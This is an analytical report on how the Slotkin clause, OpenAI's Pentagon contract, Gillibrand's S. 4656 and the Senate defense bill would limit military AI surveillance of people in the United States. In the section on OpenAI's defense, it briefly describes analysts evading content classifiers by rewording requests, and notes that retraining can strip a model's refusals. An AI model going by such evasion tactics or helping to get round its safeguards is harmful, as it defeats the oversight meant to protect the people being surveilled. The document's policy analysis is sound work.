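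Suppose an Army unit wants to use a company's AI model to profile marchers from phone location data it bought. Under an "any lawful use" term today, the company would have little basis to object unless the unit broke an existing law. On the suspicion reading, the Act's clause would make the use unlawful, so the contract would no longer allow it. On the authority reading, the unit could probably go ahead, and Anthropic would have much the same objection as it did in February.

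A statute would also bind the Pentagon whichever model it used. A company's refusal protects the public only if every capable competitor refuses too, and other companies did sign agreements with the Pentagon. A company that refuses can later change its policies or its owners. A supplier's terms may not matter at all if the Pentagon trains its own model or runs one that its developer has released for anyone to use.

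Contracts have some advantages over legislation. A company can update its terms faster than Congress can amend a law, and it can write limits to fit the known failings of its model. A contract could also protect Americans abroad, whom the first sentence of the clause leaves out. The clause wouldn't stop a company from asking for such terms, but Hegseth's January instruction would stop Pentagon officials from agreeing to them.

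The clause alone probably wouldn't have prevented the February dispute, because the two sides also disagreed about autonomous weapons. But Anthropic would have had less need for a surveillance limit in its contract if the law had already contained a strict one.

### If a company suspected a breach

A supplier would first have to find out about a prohibited use. Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts, and other companies whose models run on classified networks may not be able to either. A supplier might learn of the use from an employee with a clearance who works alongside the military, from a contractor, or from the press.

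It could then ask the Pentagon what was going on, but in his memo, Michael counted even an Anthropic executive's question about a military operation as part of the case against the company.

An employee could instead go to an inspector general or to Congress. Federal law protects employees of defense contractors from reprisals for reporting violations related to their contracts, and separate rules cover contractors for the intelligence agencies. These protections don't keep a company from losing its contracts.

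A lawsuit would be harder still. A company with a direct contract might claim that the Pentagon had exceeded its license by using the model unlawfully. The company would have a concrete injury, which people under surveillance often can't prove, so a contract case could be one of the few ways to get a judge to interpret the clause. But Claude Gov reached the Pentagon through other contractors, and an indirect supplier usually can't bring a contract claim against the government. A company that won would normally receive money rather than an order stopping the unlawful use. Secrecy could also end the case early. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), a dispute over a canceled stealth aircraft, the Supreme Court held that when state secrets prevent a court from resolving a contract claim, the court should generally leave both sides where they were.

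The company's main leverage would be to stop supplying new models. This would hurt the Pentagon, because Hegseth's memo calls for it to have the latest models within 30 days of their public release. It would also carry the greatest risk of retaliation, because under the September ruling the Pentagon may treat a supplier as a security risk for its actions, including withholding a model, whatever its motives.

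The First Amendment might not protect a company that the government punishes for refusing to take part in something. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) argues that such punishment isn't automatically retaliation for speech. The essay finds evidence of retaliation in Anthropic's case because Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company's views so openly, but a more careful secretary would not leave that evidence.

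Slotkin's clause has no protection against retaliation, though it might help a company indirectly, because the Pentagon would find it awkward to tell a judge that a supplier was dangerous for refusing to help it break the law. In February, Anthropic was refusing uses that the Pentagon said were lawful, whereas a company relying on the clause could say it was only holding the Pentagon to an act of Congress. But the Pentagon would answer that it had a "legal basis" and that the company had misunderstood the facts, many of which would be classified. To protect suppliers more firmly, Congress could bar the Pentagon from designating a company a supply-chain risk for refusing, in good faith, to support a use that the company reasonably believes is illegal, while still letting the Pentagon buy from someone else.

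## OpenAI's contract and the eight-company agreements

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February 2026, the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. OpenAI published parts of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which it posted the next day and expanded on 2 March.

### What the February terms allowed

The first version of OpenAI's contract let the Pentagon use its models "for all lawful purposes", essentially the standard Anthropic had refused. When the Pentagon handled private information for intelligence work, it had to comply with the Fourth Amendment, the National Security Act, FISA, Executive Order 12333 and any Pentagon directives "requiring a defined foreign intelligence purpose". The terms also barred "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information, "as consistent with these authorities".

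These terms added little to existing law. Monitoring under even a very loose rule would not be "unconstrained". The word "private" left out public posts, and perhaps purchased data too, since intelligence agencies have treated such data as publicly available. The Pentagon could have accepted these terms without giving up anything it believed it could lawfully do. That may explain why it seemed to grant OpenAI the same limits it had just refused Anthropic, which Laperruque found perplexing.

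Some people inside OpenAI also had doubts. Noam Brown, a researcher at the company, wrote that the original language left "legitimate questions unanswered", especially about new ways AI might enable legal surveillance, according to TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people*.

### "Intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance

The March additions are two sentences. Under the first, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". In the second, the Department accepts that this prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of them, including by buying or using "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

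The published terms do not define "intentionally" or "deliberately". In law, a person can intend a result by aiming at it, or sometimes by knowing that it is practically certain to follow. Suppose an Army unit looking for foreign spies has a model map the movements of every phone near a base in Michigan. The unit knows that nearly all the phones belong to Americans, but it isn't looking for Americans. Its surveillance of them is intentional only if knowledge is enough. If the unit instead picks out the woman from the Detroit march and traces her phone, the surveillance is intentional under either definition.

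The government is used to the narrower definition. Section 702 forbids the NSA to "intentionally target" anyone in the United States, and the government does not count incidental collection as a violation. Laperruque argues that agencies think about purchased data in much the same way, in that they don't set out to buy Americans' records but assume some will be included. Senator Slotkin's surveillance clause doesn't contain either word, but the government could try a similar argument about using AI "for" monitoring.

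It is also unclear whether analyzing data counts as surveillance. According to Laperruque, the government has long maintained that only collecting data counts, and that searching its own files for an American does not. The contract's reference to the "use" of purchased information suggests that analysis counts too. But Laperruque asks whether the military could still use OpenAI's tools to profile people who visited certain websites, or to work out travel patterns in the stretches of border designated "National Defense Areas". Profiling is one of the four activities listed in Slotkin's clause, but the published contract terms do not mention it.

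The reference to commercial data still matters, because the talks with Anthropic reportedly failed over bulk data on Americans. It does not stop the Pentagon from buying such data, only from using it to deliberately track Americans. Records that carry an advertising ID but no name probably count as "identifiable", since a phone's overnight location often reveals its owner.

In one respect the contract looks stricter than the clause, because it has no exception for people the military has good reason to suspect. Read literally, it would stop the Army from using ChatGPT to track a soldier who had met a foreign intelligence officer. The parties are very unlikely to have wanted that. To avoid that result, the Department could argue that the opening words of the March language, "Consistent with applicable laws", limit the ban to surveillance the law already forbids. The additions would then achieve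 almost nothing. OpenAI would presumably answer that the words explain why the ban exists.

The contract and the clause also protect different people. A foreign student at the Detroit march is neither a US person nor a national, so only the clause would cover the student. An American living in Berlin has a slightly better case under the contract than under the first sentence of the clause, but that case would probably still fail because of the word "domestic".

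### The excluded intelligence agencies

OpenAI also announced that the Department had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the company's services. Laperruque takes this to include the DIA and considers it a meaningful restriction, given how much data those agencies hold. The exclusion does not appear in the contract sentences OpenAI published, so it is hard to tell how binding it is.

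OpenAI's accounts of how the exclusion could end differ a little. Its website refers to "a new agreement", while a post by its chief executive, Sam Altman, reproduced by Townhall, refers to "a follow-on modification to our contract". A modification sounds easier to obtain than a new agreement. The Intercept (2026) described the company's messaging that week as muddled.

The boundary of the exclusion is also unclear. An Army counterintelligence unit does intelligence work but is not an agency like the NSA, and a base security office is not an intelligence organization. Laperruque asks what would happen in a joint task force, or if an intelligence agency asked another part of the Pentagon to run a task for it. Cyber Command, for instance, shares a base with the NSA but is not part of the intelligence community.

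### OpenAI's defense and its weak points

OpenAI relies more on its control of the technology than on the contract's wording. It runs its models in the cloud instead of letting the Pentagon install copies on its own devices. OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over its safety software, and its engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work alongside the government. The software includes classifiers, programs that sort requests or answers into categories such as permitted and forbidden. OpenAI says this arrangement lets it "independently verify" that the Pentagon stays within the company's limits, and that its contract has more guardrails than Anthropic's had.

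A company that runs its own filters can block at least some requests, whereas Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov. However, a filter relies mainly on text, so it can flag a request to profile a protester but cannot determine whether an Army unit has a documented reason to investigate that protester. An analyst who learns which words trigger the filter can avoid them by calling the same request a "force protection assessment".

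OpenAI also says that the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules as they exist today, so a later administration couldn't loosen the limits by rewriting the rules. The published text supports this better for weapons than for surveillance, because it gives the date of the weapons directive, 25 January 2023, but refers only to "applicable" Pentagon directives on intelligence. If the Pentagon weakened its directive on collecting information about civilians, the new version would arguably be the applicable one. Even if the contract fixed the old rules in place, a stricter new law would still apply, so Slotkin's clause would bind the Pentagon whatever the contract allowed.

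Secrecy is a harder problem for OpenAI. Laperruque points out that the executive branch has never published its legal reasoning for why buying Americans' data complies with the Fourth Amendment. OpenAI could ask whether a use was lawful, be told yes, and have no way to check. Brown thought the March language fixed the gap he had described, but he added that people's safety should not depend on trusting AI companies or spy agencies.

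OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. But federal contractors must often keep working while a dispute is pending, and OpenAI has not published its terms on disputes. The company would also have to consider what happened to Anthropic.

### Eight companies on classified networks

OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and added Oracle a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). SpaceX was on the list because it had absorbed xAI, the maker of the Grok models. Several of the others mainly supply computing power, so the company that builds a model may not be the one that runs it.

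The War Department's official announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, gives the permitted purpose as "lawful operational use". The companies would deploy their products on networks the Pentagon rates Impact Level 6, which handle information classified up to secret, and on more restricted Impact Level 7 networks. The announcement says the agreements would support intelligence, warfighting and office work. It does not mention surveillance of Americans or OpenAI's exclusion of intelligence agencies.

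The Department has not published the contracts. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 6 July that the Department had given Congress no details beyond that phrase, despite earlier requests. She asked whether all eight companies had the same terms, whether OpenAI's February language still applied, and whether the Pentagon had offered any of them narrower language than it offered Anthropic. She also asked whether the Department used or planned to use AI to analyze bulk data on Americans, and whether the contracts allowed "incidental, non-targeted surveillance", which the word "deliberate" in OpenAI's terms may not cover.

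Far more people use the Pentagon's unclassified platform, GenAI.mil, which opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. By May, more than 1.3 million people had used it, about two in five of its intended users. In five months they had written tens of millions of prompts and set up hundreds of thousands of agents, AI programs that carry out multi-step tasks. Warren objected that the Department was citing usage as proof of success.

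On 31 August the Department added versions of ChatGPT and Grok to its enterprise generative AI portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Both are approved for sensitive unclassified data, and the Pentagon expects staff to use ChatGPT for document-heavy work such as planning, policy and logistics.

An unclassified platform can still matter for surveillance, because public posts are unclassified and purchased phone locations often are too. The existing rules are weakest for this kind of data. A security officer could paste a protester's posts into an ordinary office AI assistant without using a classified network.

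### The June memorandum

President Trump set the current policy for military and intelligence AI on 5 June, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It replaced President Biden's October 2024 memorandum and the guidance issued under it, including the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). The framework called for lists of prohibited and "high-impact" uses of AI and for minimum practices to manage the risks. One prohibited use was profiling or tracking people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, which is very close to the second sentence of Slotkin's clause.

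The new memorandum forbids agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" and requires their use of AI to be consistent with civil liberties, the Constitution and the laws that protect citizens' privacy. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses this as "lip service", but the memorandum does make commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance. It bans only surveillance that is already unlawful or that nobody has authorized. If the Army's lawyers think a purchase of phone locations is legal, the memorandum lets analysts run AI on the data. It also gives nobody a right to enforce it in court.

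The memorandum ordered the White House budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, to issue a more specific policy within 90 days, by 3 September. The policy was to govern AI in national security systems and include reporting requirements. No version had been made public by early December. The government may have issued one without publishing it, and the memorandum also calls for a classified annex. The public cannot yet tell whether the policy exists, limits the use of Americans' data or requires agencies to keep logs.

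Another part of the memorandum threatens OpenAI's main safeguard, its filters, because a filter prevents use when it refuses a request. Agencies must ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that personnel depend on, or materially modify it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". OpenAI could reply that the approval condition applies to the whole list, not just to modifications, and that the Pentagon approved its filters when it signed the contract. The grammar allows this reading, but it is a weak defense for a company in a dispute with its customer. The memorandum also directs agencies, as far as the law permits, to terminate contracts with companies whose conduct is repeatedly inconsistent with its policies. It allows temporary waivers where national security requires them.

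The law firm Crowell & Moring expected the government to turn the memorandum's principles into contract requirements, according to its client note *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). The Pentagon already sets conditions for AI suppliers. In October, its contracting policy office sent purchasing officials guidance supporting Trump's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", according to Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026). The Pentagon could use similar guidance to require records of searches on Americans.

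### Who could detect a breach

To prove a breach of the first sentence of Slotkin's clause, someone would have to show that the Pentagon used AI to monitor a person in the United States and that it had no individualized, articulable legal basis. The AI system's logs could show the monitoring, but evidence about the legal basis would mostly be in case files and approvals.

Access to the logs depends on who operates the model:

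| Arrangement | Who sees prompts and logs | Who can refuse a request | Who could audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker hosts the model and runs its filters | The Department, the maker's software and perhaps its cleared staff | The maker | The maker, for its own terms; Pentagon inspectors and Congress |
| The model runs on a classified network that the maker cannot reach | The Department and perhaps the contractor running the platform | Department administrators; the model, if its training makes it refuse | Pentagon inspectors and cleared congressional staff |
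| The Department holds the model's weights | The Department alone | The Department, which can retrain the model to comply | The same officials, if the Department kept logs |

These arrangements can overlap. OpenAI's contract is for classified systems, but the company runs its own safety software there, so its models belong in the table with those hosted by their makers. OpenAI has not said publicly whether its staff can read Pentagon prompts, how long anyone keeps them, or whom an employee could tell about a suspicious one. Claude Gov fits the second arrangement.

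Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run it with ordinary software. The Department could download published weights or train its own model, and no outside company would then know what analysts asked it. The German broadcaster DW describes Reflection as a maker of open-source AI, though Warren noted in July that the company had yet to release a model. Training a model to refuse certain requests offers little protection, because engineers can remove most refusals with a modest amount of further training.

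An AI company that can see prompts still has drawbacks as a monitor, because it has a commercial reason not to look too closely and its filters may block lawful work. But it is the only potential witness in the table outside the government. The June memorandum discourages the Pentagon from giving it any power to refuse.

Inspectors would have trouble with the volume of prompts. If GenAI.mil users wrote 30 million prompts in five months, reading them at a minute each would take 500,000 hours. If 50 of those prompts produced unlawful profiles, a random check of one prompt in a thousand would have about a 5% chance of including any of them. Inspectors would do better to search for prompts that combine a person's name with words about protest or religion, or to use another model to find them. Using a model this way would itself be AI monitoring of people in the United States, though probably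 with their consent. Agents make the job harder because one instruction can set off dozens of searches that the original prompt never mentions.

The Pentagon also has few specialists to do this work. In February, its office for the responsible use of AI had only three of its ten authorized positions filled, according to a study by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, described in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The same study found that Pentagon AI projects did not always closely follow the Department's guidelines, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026). That finding covers AI projects in general, so it is not evidence of illegal surveillance, but it is a reason to doubt that projects will follow internal guidelines without enforcement.

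### One question about an activist

Suppose an analyst in a base security office in Michigan asks a general-purpose AI assistant to summarize everything known about a man who organizes marches in Detroit. The assistant can search his public posts, purchased phone location data and the base's incident reports. It writes a page about his politics, friends and weekly routine, and predicts which march he will lead next.

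The office has used AI to profile a person in the United States, but the prompt doesn't show why. The log would look the same whether the office had opened an inquiry that morning, after a caller reported that the man had offered someone money to burn down a guard post, or the analyst had seen his name on a flyer.

If the clause requires suspicion of a particular person, it permits the search about the reported arson plot and bans the search prompted by the flyer. If general authority is enough, the office might justify both searches by its duty to protect the base, unless it only wanted to follow the person's political activity. OpenAI's terms might not stop either search, because a single summary of data the office already holds is not clearly "tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", and a base security office is not an intelligence agency.

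To show that the office had an individualized basis and stayed within it, an auditor would need these records:

- the facts about this man, where they came from, and when the office learned them
- the law or rule that allows the office to look into those facts, with a case number
- the analyst's purpose and the name of anyone who approved the search
- the full prompt, every later step the assistant took, and each database it searched
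- how the office obtained each set of data
- the assistant's answer, the other people it named, and where the office sent it

If the clause accepts general authority, the office could probably just cite a law or rule. If it requires suspicion, the facts matter most, and they have to predate the search. A justification written the day before can't draw on the search's results. Once the analyst has the summary, the same assistant could list reasons to consider the man a threat, and it would find some in almost any file of that length.

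The records of the search would show whether it went too far. A report of planned arson might justify checking whether the man's phone had been near the guard post, but it would hardly justify listing everyone who had spent the night at his house, since including each person would require a separate basis.

The clause does not require the office to keep any of these records, but the software could easily collect some of them. For example, the assistant could require the analyst to enter a case number and a one-sentence explanation before it searched for a named person. A careless or dishonest analyst could paste in the same number every time, but an auditor would then find one case number attached to five hundred names.

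## Rival bills and the 2027 defense authorization bill

Senator Slotkin's surveillance clause is one of several attempts in Congress to limit what the Pentagon can do with AI domestically. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand has written the most detailed alternative. The version closest to becoming law is a single sentence in the Senate's draft of the annual defense bill. It keeps much of Slotkin's wording but omits the phrase "individualized, articulable legal basis", on which most of her clause's effect depends.

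### Gillibrand's list

Gillibrand, a New York Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, introduced S. 4656 on 2 June 2026. Slotkin's clause names broad activities such as monitoring and profiling. Section 6 of the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026) instead describes the steps of an analyst's work. The Department could not use AI to "acquire, collect, ingest, retain, query, correlate, analyze, or disseminate" information about a US person located in the United States for any of these purposes:

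- **Identity matching:** working out who someone is by comparing datasets.
- **Tracking or pattern-of-life analysis:** using data over time to infer a person's habits, movements, associations or routines.
- **Link analysis:** mapping a person's contacts, associations, activities or movements.
- **Scoring:** giving a person a risk score, a threat score or another prediction.
- **Dossiers:** creating or keeping a watchlist, profile or similar record organized around a person.
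- **Selection:** picking a person out for investigative, operational or law enforcement attention.

The list settles some questions that Slotkin's four verbs leave open. If a soldier photographs one face in a crowd and a program searches several databases for the person's name, that is identity matching. An NSA analyst who has a model search for an American's messages is making a query, so the ban applies if the analyst wants to build a dossier. The verbs also include "acquire" and "retain", so the ban can apply before any analysis starts if the Department uses AI to gather or keep the data.

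Gillibrand's bill protects fewer people. The list does not cover a foreign student at the Detroit march, who is not a US person, or an American in Berlin. The bill borrows FISA's definition of a US person, which includes some organizations, so it may protect a protest coalition as an organization. But a model's report that a crowd was young and mostly from out of state would probably not concern any particular US person.

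The list also covers some harmless work. If the Army used a model to predict which of its mechanics were about to quit, it would need their consent or another exception, because the model would be making a "predictive assessment" of each mechanic and the mechanics are US persons. The same goes for a military hospital that scores patients for suicide risk, and perhaps for software that picks which eighteen-year-olds see recruiting ads. The list does not cover a drone that finds people on rooftops after a hurricane without identifying them, though the suspicion reading of Slotkin's clause might prohibit that use.

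### The documented predicate

The Department may use AI to select someone for attention only if the activity is "expressly authorized by Federal law and supported by a lawful and documented predicate". The bill does not define "predicate", but it requires legal authority separately, so the word presumably means facts about the person.

This wording separates legal authority from the supporting facts, which Slotkin's phrase "legal basis" combines. A government lawyer would need both, and someone would have to record the facts in a file that an inspector could request. The bill doesn't expressly require that record to be written before the search, though "supported by" suggests that it should be.

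It is less clear how much of the list the condition covers. The bill places it inside the item on selection. Under a literal reading, the Department could use AI to select a suspect if it had a documented predicate, but it could use AI to track that suspect or map the suspect's contacts only if one of the bill's general exceptions applied. Courts often apply a qualifier only to the last item in a list, as the Supreme Court did in *Lockhart v. United States* (2016), but they depart from that rule when the sentence or its context suggests a different reading.

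The literal reading has strange results. Suppose a judge finds probable cause that a permanent resident is stealing State Department secrets for a foreign government and issues an order naming her. The NSA could read her messages but could not use AI to work out whom she was meeting, because the bill's counterintelligence exception covers only threats to the Pentagon's own people, sites and operations. The drafters probably meant the condition to apply to the whole list. Congress could make that clear by putting the condition on its own line.

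### Cyber defense, force protection and consent

S. 4656 has the exceptions that Slotkin's clause lacks. The Department could use AI to defend its networks and critical infrastructure against malicious cyber activity, or on anyone who had given informed consent. The last exception, for force protection and counterintelligence, would let the Department use AI "to identify, assess, or warn of a specific, credible, and articulable threat".

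That rules out the argument that a base commander's general duty to protect the base justifies reading everyone's posts. But the exception requires only a specific threat, without an identified suspect. If an anonymous caller warned that somebody would set fire to a recruiting station during Saturday's march, the threat would be specific and perhaps credible, even though the Army would not know who was behind it. The exception might then allow an Army unit to use AI on everyone who planned to march, whereas the suspicion reading of Slotkin's clause would require a basis for suspecting each of them. Gillibrand's bill is therefore clearer about when the Army may begin surveillance, but less strict about how many people it may cover.

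### The rule on purchased data

Two further limits apply even when an exception does. The Department may not use AI "solely on the basis of" activity that the First Amendment or other law protects. This provision is badly written because it doesn't specify what the Department may not use AI for, and "solely" creates the same loophole as it does in Slotkin's clause. The provision isn't expressly limited to US persons, so it might give the foreign student some protection.

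The other limit concerns data that anyone can find or buy, including hacked and leaked files. The Department may not use AI to acquire, correlate or analyze such data "for the primary purpose of circumventing otherwise applicable" legal protections for US persons. This is probably the weakest part of the bill, although it seems to directly address the purchase of phone location data. An agency that believes, like the DIA, that it needs no warrant to buy location data would argue that no protection is "otherwise applicable" and that, in any case, its primary purpose is to find spies.

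The bill's list does more than the rule against circumvention to limit the use of purchased data. The list applies to "information concerning" a US person, whatever its source, so an Army unit could not use AI to turn purchased phone records into dossiers without an exception or a sufficient predicate. The rule against circumvention matters mostly when the unit has an exception, because it limits how the unit can use that exception.

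### Approval and notice

Gillibrand's bill also treats the kinds of domestic analysis on its list as "high-consequence" uses of AI. An official at least as senior as an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to approve such an application in writing before the Department used it in operations. The Department would first have to test it, have lawyers review it and set up auditable logs.

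The Secretary would have to notify the House and Senate Armed Services committees 15 days before first deploying each category of application, or within 48 hours afterward in extraordinary circumstances. The Senate bill would also require a yearly briefing and make the Department identify a human decision-maker accountable for each application.

Under these rules, Congress would learn that the Army had a system for profiling people but not whom it had profiled. One notice could cover a category of software that analysts then used ten thousand times. The bill leaves the logs of individual searches with the Department. Section 6 also sets no penalty for breaking its limits on domestic analysis. Still, a committee that knew a system existed could ask to see its logs, and Slotkin's clause does not require that Congress be notified of such systems.

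### The other Senate proposals

Senator Adam Schiff's bill is narrower on surveillance. Its "solely" test for profiling would put an existing Pentagon policy, including its loophole, into law.

Senator Mark Kelly, who also has a military AI bill with Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, had more influence on the weapons language. He promoted the phrase "ultimate human responsibility" during the committee's work on the defense bill, and it now appears in a passage of the bill about the use of force. That passage does not protect people whom the Army profiles but does not use force against. A bill by Senators Chris Coons of Delaware and Jack Reed of Rhode Island mattered more for surveillance, because the committee's wording largely follows it.

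### What reached the defense bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee reported its defense bill for fiscal 2027 on 15 June. Section 1647 of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) would add a long section on autonomous weapons and AI to the U.S. Code. It includes prohibitions covering nuclear launch decisions, domestic surveillance and lethal force without human judgment, which are the subjects of Slotkin's three bans.

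The surveillance sentence bars the Secretary from using AI for the "monitoring, tracking, profiling, or targeting" of people "reasonably believed to be in the United States". It also bars "collection, querying, or analysis" of information about them that is "not otherwise permissible under the Constitution". The ban applies "regardless of the origin of the data used", but it exempts "activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law". The list of prohibitions also begins with an exception for anything another statute provides.

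The later version keeps Slotkin's four verbs in their original order and her wording on the origin of the data. It drops the requirement of an individualized, articulable legal basis and her separate ban on using AI solely to watch protected activity.

Some of the changes would help people under surveillance. Slotkin's clause does not mention collecting or searching data, and the committee's version does. But the words "reasonably believed" could weaken the ban. If an analyst has no idea where an account holder is, the Department could argue that it had no belief about the person's location and that the ban never applied.

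The exception for lawful activities weakens the ban most. On its most natural reading, the Department may not use AI to monitor people in the United States unless the monitoring is legal. That is close to the "any lawful use" standard that the Pentagon demanded from Anthropic, but worded as a prohibition. It does not change the rules on buying phone location data. If courts decided that buying such data without a warrant was an unconstitutional search, the ban would then apply, but the courts would already have stopped the practice.

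A better argument for giving the sentence some force is that an activity is "in accordance with" a provision of law only if some provision governs it. FISA has rules for searching intercepted messages, so an analyst can follow them. No comparable statute sets rules for running a model over a broker's files, so the exception would not cover that activity and the ban would apply. A judge might like this argument because it avoids making the sentence pointless. The government would reply that the Department's general powers to buy things and gather intelligence are applicable provisions too. It would also cite a later passage, under which nothing in the section prevents "the lawful use of military capabilities".

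### A surveillance ban inside a weapons section

More basically, section 1647 may not cover surveillance at all. A subsection near its end limits the section's requirements to lethal autonomous weapons and to AI used in lethal targeting, such as software that helps confirm a target or decide whether to strike it. Everything else, which would include a model that scans protesters' posts, is "not subject to the requirements of this section".

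Section 1647 is probably limited to lethal systems because most of it turns the Pentagon's existing policy on autonomous weapons into law. That limit makes sense for the weapons rules, which require realistic combat testing and reviews by senior officials and would be excessive for something like a spreadsheet assistant. But the surveillance ban is in the same section, and the limit has no exception for it.

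A lawyer could argue that the ban still applies by distinguishing a "requirement" from a "prohibition". The section has separate headings for the two, and its list of exempt systems, which includes systems that are not weapons, lifts the requirements without mentioning the prohibitions. Courts are also reluctant to leave statutory words without effect, and a ban limited to lethal targeting software would have almost none, because the Pentagon hardly ever uses such software on people in the United States. But a ban is a requirement in ordinary English, and the exclusion is bluntly worded. Pentagon lawyers would decide first, and they could reasonably conclude that the ban doesn't apply.

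Even if a court enforced the limit, whether it protected people in the United States could depend, oddly, on how the military used the same software overseas. Suppose commanders abroad use a general-purpose language model to help confirm targets, and an Army unit in Michigan uses the same model to profile marchers. The model is arguably a capability "used in lethal targeting engagements", so the ban might cover its use in Michigan too. The ban would not cover a rival model that no commander had used for targeting.

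Negotiators could fix this in a few words by stating that the surveillance ban applies to all AI the Department uses. The same problem affects a more promising part of the section, which requires a privacy assessment for AI that uses data protected by the Privacy Act.

| | Slotkin (S. 4113) | Gillibrand (S. 4656) | Senate defense bill (S. 4784) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People covered | People and groups in the United States; perhaps Americans abroad, for protected activity | US persons located in the United States | People "reasonably believed" to be in the United States |
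| Main ban | AI monitoring, tracking, profiling or targeting without an individualized, articulable legal basis | AI analysis for the purposes on its list | AI monitoring, tracking, profiling or targeting, and some collection and searches |
| Exceptions | None | Cyber defense, specific threats to the Department, informed consent, and a documented predicate for at least some uses | Anything that accords with applicable law; probably all AI outside lethal weapons and targeting |
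| Purchased data | Same rule as other data | Same list as other data, plus a rule against getting around legal protections | Same rule as other data |
| Reporting to Congress | None | Notice before deploying a new category, and a yearly briefing | Yearly report until 2037 |

### One search under three texts

In the Michigan example, the Army counterintelligence unit bought a year of phone locations and used AI to profile everyone who had been at three protests outside the Detroit recruiting station. Suppose the system finds 60 people, including the woman with the sign and a foreign student. The unit knows only that they came to all three protests.

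Slotkin's clause bans the search for all 60 on the suspicion reading, but perhaps not on the authority reading.

Gillibrand's bill protects the woman more clearly. The unit has matched her identity across datasets, inferred where she sleeps and created a dossier about her, with no specific threat or predicate. A lawyer would not need to argue about what "legal basis" means. But the list does not protect the student, who would have to rely on the rule against using AI solely on the basis of protected activity. The unit could argue that it was also acting for the station's safety.

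Under the Senate defense bill, the unit would first argue that the ban doesn't apply because its software has nothing to do with lethal targeting. If that failed, it would argue that buying and analyzing the data was lawful. The new sentence would add little to the existing limits on such files.

The answers change if somebody broke a window at each protest. If one person broke all three, that person is probably among the 60, so each of them has about a one-in-sixty chance of being the vandal. The suspicion reading of Slotkin's clause would probably still forbid profiling all 60, because presence near a crime is rarely enough to justify suspicion. Gillibrand's bill might allow it, because three broken windows are good evidence of a specific threat to a military facility, and the unit would be using AI to identify who was behind it. The rule on purchased data wouldn't stop the unit either,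 since its main purpose would be to find the vandal rather than to evade a legal protection.

All three texts should allow the unit to trace the phone of the soldier whom cameras recorded meeting a foreign intelligence officer. Slotkin's clause allows this because the unit has facts about him, and Gillibrand's because he may be a specific threat to the Department's operations. The defense bill's ban may not apply here, but if it does, the bill allows the trace as lawful counterintelligence.

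Gillibrand's text is harder to evade when the Army has no threat to investigate, while Slotkin's, if courts read it strictly, protects bystanders better when there is a threat. The choice between them therefore depends partly on which of these situations worries Congress more.

### Slotkin's claim of success

Senator Elissa Slotkin told NOTUS in June that she expected the committee's base text to include her AI Guardrails Act. After the committee finished, her office announced that the defense bill included the act. Her office called it "the first AI regulation of its kind for the U.S. military" and said that under the act, AI "cannot be used to spy on the American people".

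She was right that her three subjects had made it in. Her statement about spying is much too strong, because the sentence it describes exempts lawful monitoring and may not apply to surveillance software. Her description of the bill as a first is more defensible. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) note in *The NDAA* that the previous year's defense act already had nearly two dozen AI provisions and banned certain foreign products such as DeepSeek. But most of the other provisions concern adopting AI, assessing models or reporting to Congress, and do not forbid the military to use AI for a particular purpose.

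One of those earlier provisions could still matter for surveillance. It requires the Department to develop, by June 2027, a common framework for assessing AI models, including whether they comply with ethical principles. But Basumallik and colleagues note that the mandatory assessments cover only "major" systems with at least 500 users a year. A profiling tool used by twenty Army analysts would fall below that threshold.

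Slotkin voted against the whole defense bill in committee. She objected to its $1.15 trillion price and its lack of provisions on the war in Iran, but said she might still support it on the Senate floor. The committee's Republicans had also defeated her amendments to stop the president from using troops to interfere in elections. She did not cite the weakened surveillance language as a reason for her vote, and her office presented that language as a victory.

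### The stalled Senate and the final talks

The House Armed Services Committee approved its own version on 4 June after heated debates about the Iran war and other matters, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). The full House then passed the bill, H.R. 8800, apparently on 22 July, the date LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026) lists for the routine motion that follows a final vote.

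The Senate bill stalled on 14 July, when a vote to end debate on whether to take it up won a 50 to 46 majority but fell short of the 60 votes needed. Democrats blocked it because of the administration's handling of the Iran war, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026). Republican leaders tried again several times that month. In mid-October, the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate's had still only cleared committee, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026).

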